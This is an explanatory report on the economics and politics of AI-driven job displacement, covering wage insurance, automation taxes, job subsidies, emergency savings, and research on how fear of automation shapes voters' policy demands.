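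Unemployment benefits protect poorly against the risk that AI creates because they stop when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Gruber's *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1994) found that benefits reduce the initial fall in food spending after a job loss but have no permanent effect on it. The clerk's $15,000 in benefits would cover about 18% of the typical $84,000 loss from displacement in a good labour market, and 9% of the $168,000 loss in a bad one.

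Wage insurance pays people who take a job at lower pay. If a worker who earned $50,000 accepts a job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap adds $5,000 a year. Private insurers probably don't offer it because the workers most likely to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it.

The United States ran a small scheme of this kind within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that until 2022 helped workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Most participants had to retrain to keep receiving extended unemployment benefits, but those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, provided the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

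Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, when workers become eligible for wage insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been refused. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded by the fourth. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, against an average of about $69,000 for those just too young to qualify.

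The gain came mainly from people finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that people settled for worse jobs, but also found that they were no more likely to move to a new industry. The scheme more than paid for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits. The earlier *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) suggested that wage insurance and retraining may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia.

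These results may not hold for a national AI programme. A few thousand people can search harder and find work without taking it from many others, but millions of displaced office workers might compete for the same jobs. The study also covers only people around 50. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, partly because few people took part.

The American rules would also have done little for the clerk, who is in her forties and would not qualify. Even if she were over 50, a typical 12% pay cut would leave her earning $52,800, which is above the limit. If her pay halved instead, she would reach the $10,000 maximum in eight months.

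Wage insurance that lasted for the rest of her career would have a much larger effect on her saving. In the example of a career in two halves, a 10% chance that her pay will halve leads her to save $2,640 a year, of which $1,140 is precautionary. If the insurance covered half the loss, she would save about $960, of which about $210 would be precautionary. Covering half the loss removes four-fifths of the precautionary saving because the worst outcomes cause most of it. The insurance would cost an average of $1,500 a year for each such clerk during the second half of her career, before any savings on other benefits.

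### Why automation can be too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that even a government that does not care about inequality should sometimes slow automation. In its model, automation lowers pay in some occupations and raises it in others, and displaced workers get only occasional chances to move to another occupation. Those who move are out of work for almost four months on average, then earn 18% less than their new colleagues because some of their skills do not transfer.

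Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders will not let them, so they spend what they have. A dollar now is worth much more to them than a dollar later.

Suppose the clerk earns $30,000 this year and will earn $45,000 next year, once she has retrained. A little more automation would lower her pay by $100 this year and raise it by $104 next year. A firm that discounts at a market interest rate of 4% treats the two amounts as equal. But if she spends everything she earns, has the logarithmic preferences of the earlier examples and cares equally about both years, the later $104 is worth only about $69 to her today.

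The firm ignores this difference, so it automates too much. A tax on automation raises the clerk's pay in the years when she needs it most. In the simplest version of the model, the government can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else by combining the tax with control over how many workers change occupation.

Beraja and Zorzi then built a more realistic version, based on the decline of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In this version, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and disappears by about the 25th year. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

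| | Without the tax | With the best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Time for automation to get halfway | 16 years | 22 years |
| How much worse off displaced workers are than others | 1.58% of consumption | 0.60% of consumption |
| Change for displaced workers | – | +0.80% |
| Change for other workers | – | −0.19% |
| Change for workers who start their careers later | – | −0.08% |

The overall gain is 0.20% of consumption, down from 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft. At the clerk's spending of $54,000 a year, displaced workers gain the equivalent of about $430 a year and other workers lose about $100.

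Giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost the government an average of $19,116 each, or about $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. The tax is therefore attractive mainly because governments are unlikely to pay that much.

The argument for slowing automation does not depend on precautionary saving and would hold even if workers faced no individual risk. Savings weaken it, because workers with a reserve do not need to borrow. When Beraja and Zorzi assumed that households had less wealth they could easily spend, the gain from slowing automation rose from 0.20% to 0.24%. They also note that language-based AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than factory workers or cashiers. But the gain would be larger if AI lowers pay faster than earlier automation did, as they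 found when they simulated a faster change.

The loss from delaying automation depends on how much automation adds to living standards. In this model it raises consumption by only 5.3% over forty years, or about 0.13% a year. The estimate that Barr cited for AI's effect on productivity growth is at least twice as large. If that estimate is right, each year of delay would sacrifice far more consumption than it does in the model, and the best tax would probably be smaller.

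The tax would also be temporary. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) reports that the best robot tax is zero in its main case, but it compares economies that have finished adjusting. Beraja and Zorzi also recommend no tax in the long run, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A permanent tax needs another justification, such as paying for transfers. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, find that the best policy for workers choosing by majority vote is to tax capital more than labour and use the money for a partial basic income.

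Governments might not need a new tax to slow automation. According to Beraja and Zorzi, the American tax code seems to favour automation, so temporarily lowering those subsidies would have the same effect as a new tax. South Korea, for example, reduced its tax credit for automation. Governments could also require firms to pay severance to the workers they displace. All of these measures are harder to apply to AI than to robots, because the same software may help one clerk and replace another.

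### Paying employers to keep workers

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, recommends subsidising jobs that AI threatens. In its model, AI improves by learning from the people who use it. Better AI makes every worker more productive but also gives employers more chances to replace workers. Employers who do so ignore that AI will learn less with fewer people using it, which slows everyone's productivity growth.

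In Wang and Wong's model, the best subsidy equals the value of what AI learns from each employed worker. They call it constrained optimal, meaning it gives the best result possible when jobseekers and employers need time to find each other. Fornaro and Wolf's model also has an employment subsidy, but its purpose is to support spending.

Wang and Wong estimate that, without the subsidy, AI would more than triple productivity and cut employment by 23%, with half of the loss occurring in the first five years. The subsidy would raise welfare by 26.6% in the short run and by more than 50% in the long run.

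Very little evidence supports these numbers. In the long run, AI stops improving when it loses capability as fast as it learns, so the share of people with jobs settles at

rate of decay ÷ rate of learning = 0.462 ÷ 0.632 = 73%,

compared with 95% before AI. Wang and Wong took the decay rate from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. They based the learning rate partly on a setting that engineers choose when training neural networks. Neither number measures how much AI learns from office workers. With an alternative decay rate that they also mention, based on an error rate of 4% a month, employment would settle at 77%.

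The model also assumes that workers do not mind risk, so they have no reason to save as a precaution. If the subsidy made workers feel safer, that would be a further benefit, which Wang and Wong do not count.

### Helping people who have no reserve

Wage insurance and job subsidies help people once AI threatens or takes their work, but many households already cannot pay for a car repair. The British government spent more than £8 billion in 2023–24 on tax breaks and bonuses for saving, and the richest tenth of households received about ten times as much as the poorest fifth. Broome and colleagues found little evidence that these incentives increase saving among the people most at risk.

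Many more workers take part in savings schemes when enrolment is automatic. In a trial by the research group Nest Insight, employers paid part of each new worker's wages into a savings account unless the worker opted out, and 47% saved this way, compared with 1% in similar schemes that workers had to ask to join.

Broome and colleagues propose putting 2% of pay into an emergency account as part of a higher pension contribution. Once the account held £1,000, further payments would go into the pension. Someone earning £30,000 would reach that limit in 20 months. That would cover a small emergency but is only about two weeks' pay.

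When Britain raised pension contributions in 2018 and 2019, workers cut their spending by 34p for each pound of lost take-home pay and covered the rest by saving less or borrowing more. Those with the least in the bank cut their spending by up to 75p per pound. Unlike a pension, an emergency account would give them savings they could withdraw when needed, but they would live on less while they built it up.

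Broome and colleagues would also let people borrow from their pension savings, up to £15,000 or 20% of the total, whichever is less, and repay the loan as their earnings allow. Americans can already borrow from many workplace pensions, and about 90% of borrowers repay without significantly reducing their contributions. Such loans suit a temporary loss of income. If AI permanently halved the clerk's pay, she would have to repay the loan out of her lower salary or retire with a smaller pension.

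### Who would qualify

Any programme for people displaced by AI has to decide which job losses qualify. Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how difficult this is. Investigators had to determine whether imports or new technology had caused a layoff, and they approved about 61% of applications. Their decisions varied so much that *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) could use the nearly random assignment of cases to investigators to measure the programme's effects.

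It may be hard to tell whether AI caused a job loss. An insurer may buy software, lose customers and close an office in the same year. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it if doing so would cost them money. Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of the US Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs, which mainly cover data collection and training, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and would order a study of a rapid assistance programme for affected workers, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, an Indiana researcher urged lawmakers to set common definitions first, according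 to Senator Banks's office (2026).

Requiring a layoff to qualify would also exclude young people whom employers never hire, and wage insurance could not help them because they have no earlier wage to insure. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* is broader. According to PolicyRisk, it would pay for training and give priority to recent graduates and people whose wages have fallen, as well as displaced workers, with funding tied to temporary tax changes for AI data centres.

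Governments could avoid having to determine why each worker lost a job by insuring everyone whose pay falls afterward, but that would cost more. If one worker in 11 lost a job to AI over five years, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, and each claimed the $5,600 that the average recipient of American wage insurance received, the payments would total about $80 billion, or $16 billion a year. Covering workers displaced for other reasons would add to that. Governments would recover some of the money through taxes and lower unemployment benefits, but the payments would replace only about 7% of the typical $84,000 loss.

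## How income risk from automation shapes political demands

Wage insurance, job subsidies and taxes on automation depend on voter support. A claims clerk who is worried about AI could support these policies, but she could also save more, retrain or move to a steadier job without seeking government help. Studies of earlier automation find that workers at greater risk want somewhat more public protection. The evidence on AI is less consistent, but it suggests that worried workers favor taxing or restricting the technology over raising benefits.

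### Why risk should raise demand for public insurance

In a 1981 model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, voters care only about their present income. People who earn less than average want taxes and transfers, and people who earn more do not. A clerk's fear of losing income to automation would therefore not affect her political demands until her pay fell.

Later models assume that voters consider risks to their future income. Thewissen and Rueda's *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019) describes two influential ones from 2001. Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein treat insurance like most other goods, which people want more of as they get richer. A well-paid worker therefore wants more insurance than a badly paid one who faces the same risk. Torben Iversen and David Soskice assume that everyone is equally likely to lose a job, but that workers with specialised skills have more trouble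 finding another and so want more protection. Philipp Rehm (2009) measures risk by the unemployment rate in a person's occupation. Thewissen and Rueda argue that risk also depends on how routine a job is, and that risk should affect high earners' views most because they have more to lose.

Most of these models leave out savings, but a small example shows how savings could matter. Suppose everyone earns $60,000 a year, one worker in ten loses a year's pay, and a tax on the other nine funds a benefit. With the logarithmic preferences of the earlier examples, the benefit the clerk would vote for, as a share of her pay, is

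9p(1 + a) − (1 − p)a,

where p is her own chance of losing her job and a is her savings as a share of a year's pay.

| Her chance of losing her job | Benefit she wants with no savings | With $30,000 saved | With $60,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $27,000 | $12,000 | none |
| 7.5% | $40,500 | $33,000 | $25,500 |
| 10% | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |

A worker at average risk pays a fair price for the insurance and wants full cover however much she has saved. At half the average risk, the insurance costs her twice what she expects to get back, so she would rather rely on her savings. Above the average risk of 10%, other workers subsidise her, and she wants as much cover as she can get. Savings therefore weaken support mainly among people who think they are safer than most. If the scheme also had running costs, savings would weaken support among people at average risk too.

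This is theory, and there is little direct evidence on whether savings have this effect. In Luxembourg, workers who felt threatened by new technology paid more into private pensions, but they may also have wanted more help from the state.

### How earlier automation affected voters

Thewissen and Rueda analyzed European Social Survey interviews with 64,639 people in 17 countries between 2002 and 2012. About 65% agreed that the government should reduce income differences. After they adjusted for income, education and other characteristics, people whose work was one standard deviation more routine were 1.8 percentage points more likely to agree.

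Office clerks had the most routine work of any group and general managers the least. This difference in routine work implies that a clerk is about 7 percentage points more likely to want redistribution than a manager with the same income and education. On the survey's five-point scale, the implied gap in support between clerks and managers is slightly larger than the gap between unemployed and employed people.

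When Thewissen and Rueda accounted for the unemployment rate in each occupation, the effect of routine work shrank by about two-fifths. Fear of unemployment could explain that part. Routine workers were no less trusting of the police or the courts, so general discontent is unlikely to explain the rest. But people choose their occupations. The survey question is also about inequality, so someone who wants smaller income gaps may not be thinking about insuring herself.

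Automation has also helped parties of the radical right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated which jobs people would probably have held before automation, because their current jobs may already reflect its effects. A man who lost his place on an assembly line may now drive a van, for example. They measured each person's exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjustment for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation.

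*We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the study, used robot adoption in other countries to remove the influence of local conditions. People more exposed to automation felt worse off, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics. These findings are compatible with those of Thewissen and Rueda, because a worker may want more public help, doubt that the governing parties will provide it, and vote for a party that promises to protect people like her in other ways.

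### An experiment on fear of automation

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested whether fear itself changes political views. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, they asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%, with 18% seeing no risk and 38% putting the chance above half.

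Golin and Rauh then told a random half of the sample the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. This average was worse than some people expected and better than others did. For each 100 points by which it exceeded a person's own guess, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations. This measure combined views on taxes, basic income, early retirement and unemployment benefits.

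Most of the change came from people who received bad news. Those who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and put their chance of joining a union 9 points higher. Good news did not clearly lower support for redistribution. Neither kind of news changed people's plans to retrain or switch occupation. Golin and Rauh did not ask about saving.

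Such large surprises are rare. If news about AI raised the clerk's estimate of her risk by 10 points, the experiment implies a change of only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The true effect may be larger, because people probably believed only part of what they read. Among workers who were already more afraid, the link with redistribution was about four times as strong, but some of that difference must come from other ways in which frightened workers differ from calm ones.

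### What people who fear AI want

Highly educated workers now feel at risk from automation too. In the OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, about 35% of respondents at every level of education thought an AI tool such as ChatGPT was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The table shows support for four responses to new technology, adjusted for income, education, age, sex and job security.

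| Policy | Support among people who fear AI will take their job | Support among people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on robots | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Unemployment benefits | about half | slightly less |
| Adult training | about 53% | over 60% |

People who fear automation support robot taxes much more than others do, but they support unemployment benefits hardly any more. This may be because benefits would replace only a small part of what a clerk stands to lose, whereas a tax that kept her in her job would prevent the loss. Training may appeal less to people who expect to lose their jobs soon, because it takes time to help.

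In countries that already spend a lot on social programmes, frightened people were less eager than those elsewhere to expand benefits or introduce a basic income, but they supported robot taxes just as much. These findings are correlations, so they cannot prove that fear caused the support.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli, Colantone, Stanig and Aina Gallego showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

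Many workers in occupations exposed to AI expect it to make them more productive and better paid. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that Western Europeans in exposed occupations are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Their views might change sharply if they came to expect losses instead, since Thewissen and Rueda's argument implies that well-paid people have the most income to insure.

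*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds a different result in European Social Survey data for 26 countries, where greater exposure to AI is associated with more support for the radical right. It measures exposure by comparing the text of AI patents with the tasks people do, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so the jobs it counts as exposed may resemble those that older software was already replacing. The two findings still conflict, and nobody has compared the measures on the same voters.

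Using AI can also make people more supportive of progressive social policies without making them feel more at risk. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found this in *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom used generative AI. Those who did also liked the technology better. Concern for other workers might explain the shift in policy views, but self-insurance does not. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the fieldwork took place in mid-2023 and that the usual link between risk and demand for insurance may return as AI spreads.

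### Why concern has not become a movement

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Of those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Yet party leaders hardly mentioned AI or automation in their Facebook posts, and party programmes gave them little space.

Researchers randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Two months later, the statements had no measurable effect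 on policy views.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, so a politician who talked about AI would not reliably rally supporters. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that, in the United States and Germany, telling people about research on automation calmed their fears but changed their demand for policy in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before.

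*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while human extinction had the least. This does not contradict Battiston and colleagues, because a message about jobs can be more persuasive than other messages about AI and still not move many people to act.

Support for limits on AI extends beyond people who fear for their pay. In an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered American voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean the United States loses its lead over China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

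### The coalition problem

Suppose an insurer employs a manager on $150,000 with $600,000 in shares, a clerk on $60,000 with $20,000 in shares, and a call-centre agent on $35,000 with no shares or savings. Parliament considers a tax on automation that would save some jobs but lower share prices by 5%, which would cost the manager $30,000 and the clerk $1,000. If losing a job costs 1.4 years' pay, as Davis and von Wachter found for good labour markets, the manager gains from the tax only if it cuts his chance of losing his job by more than 14 percentage points. The clerk gains if the tax cuts the clerk's chance by more than 1.2 points, and the agent gains from any cut.

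The manager also has savings to live on, so he needs public benefits less. The agent needs them most. The clerk is in between, since she still earns full pay and can save, but not enough to replace a career's income. A majority for protecting workers would probably need people like her, because the richest tenth of households own almost 90% of household-owned shares but cast only about a tenth of the votes.

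In the OECD survey, people on lower incomes were more likely to support basic income and higher unemployment benefits, while people on higher incomes were more likely to support training. Income made no clear difference to support for robot taxes. People who think that many benefit claimants are undeserving opposed basic income and higher unemployment benefits, but they were more likely than others to favour robot taxes. A tax on automation could therefore unite voters, such as clerks and agents, whom a larger welfare state would divide. But it could fail to help the agent if the firm replaces her anyway.

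*AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos, found that 51% of American workers expected AI at work to benefit only or mostly owners and executives, and only 6% expected it to benefit mostly workers. But Colantone told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so they create resources that could fund redistribution. Whether governments use those resources depends on whether enough voters demand it.

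Politicians who wanted to build such a coalition would first have to know who belongs to it. Battiston and colleagues think uncertainty about who will win and lose is one reason parties avoid the subject. They also cite evidence that promises to protect workers from automation win less support than promises to protect them from offshoring or immigration.

### How gradual change affects support

Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace fewer than 2% of workers a year. These workers will be spread across different firms and towns, and many will be busy looking for work, so they are unlikely to organise as the workers of a closing steel mill might. Many more people can fear losing their jobs, and much earlier. A tenth of the workers in the Boston Fed survey already feared losing their own job to AI.

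People have more reason to share the risk of automation before they know whether they will lose income. Suppose AI will halve the pay of 30 out of 100 clerks, ten in each of the next three years. Today every clerk faces a 30% risk and would gain from a scheme that spreads the loss. After two years, the 80 clerks who have kept their pay face a risk of 12.5%. After three years, the remaining 70 are safe and would pay less tax if the scheme ended. If a government waits until the losses are visible, most of the clerks may no longer want to pay for the scheme. But if AI keeps improving, nobody can be sure they are safe, and support could last longer.

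Support for a programme could also depend on how long it covers people. In the Danish interviews, about half of people saw no chance of being unemployed in the coming year, so they would expect to pay tax for a one-year scheme and get nothing back. Only 18% of the Americans in Golin and Rauh's study saw no risk over ten years. The countries and questions differ, but the comparison suggests long-term insurance against lower pay could appeal to more people than a temporary emergency fund.

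Early fear may also discourage people from taking part in politics. Golin and Rauh found signs that bad news made workers less likely to vote, though the effect was small and uncertain. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) summarises experiments by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs. Seeing AI as a replacement for workers lowered people's political engagement and their view of democracy's legitimacy. The researchers suggest that telling people democratic choices can still shape the technology might counteract this.

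Distrust and saving could reinforce each other. A clerk who doubts that the government will help her may save more and then see less reason to vote for public insurance. No study described here has tracked both the savings and the votes of the same workers, so this remains a guess.
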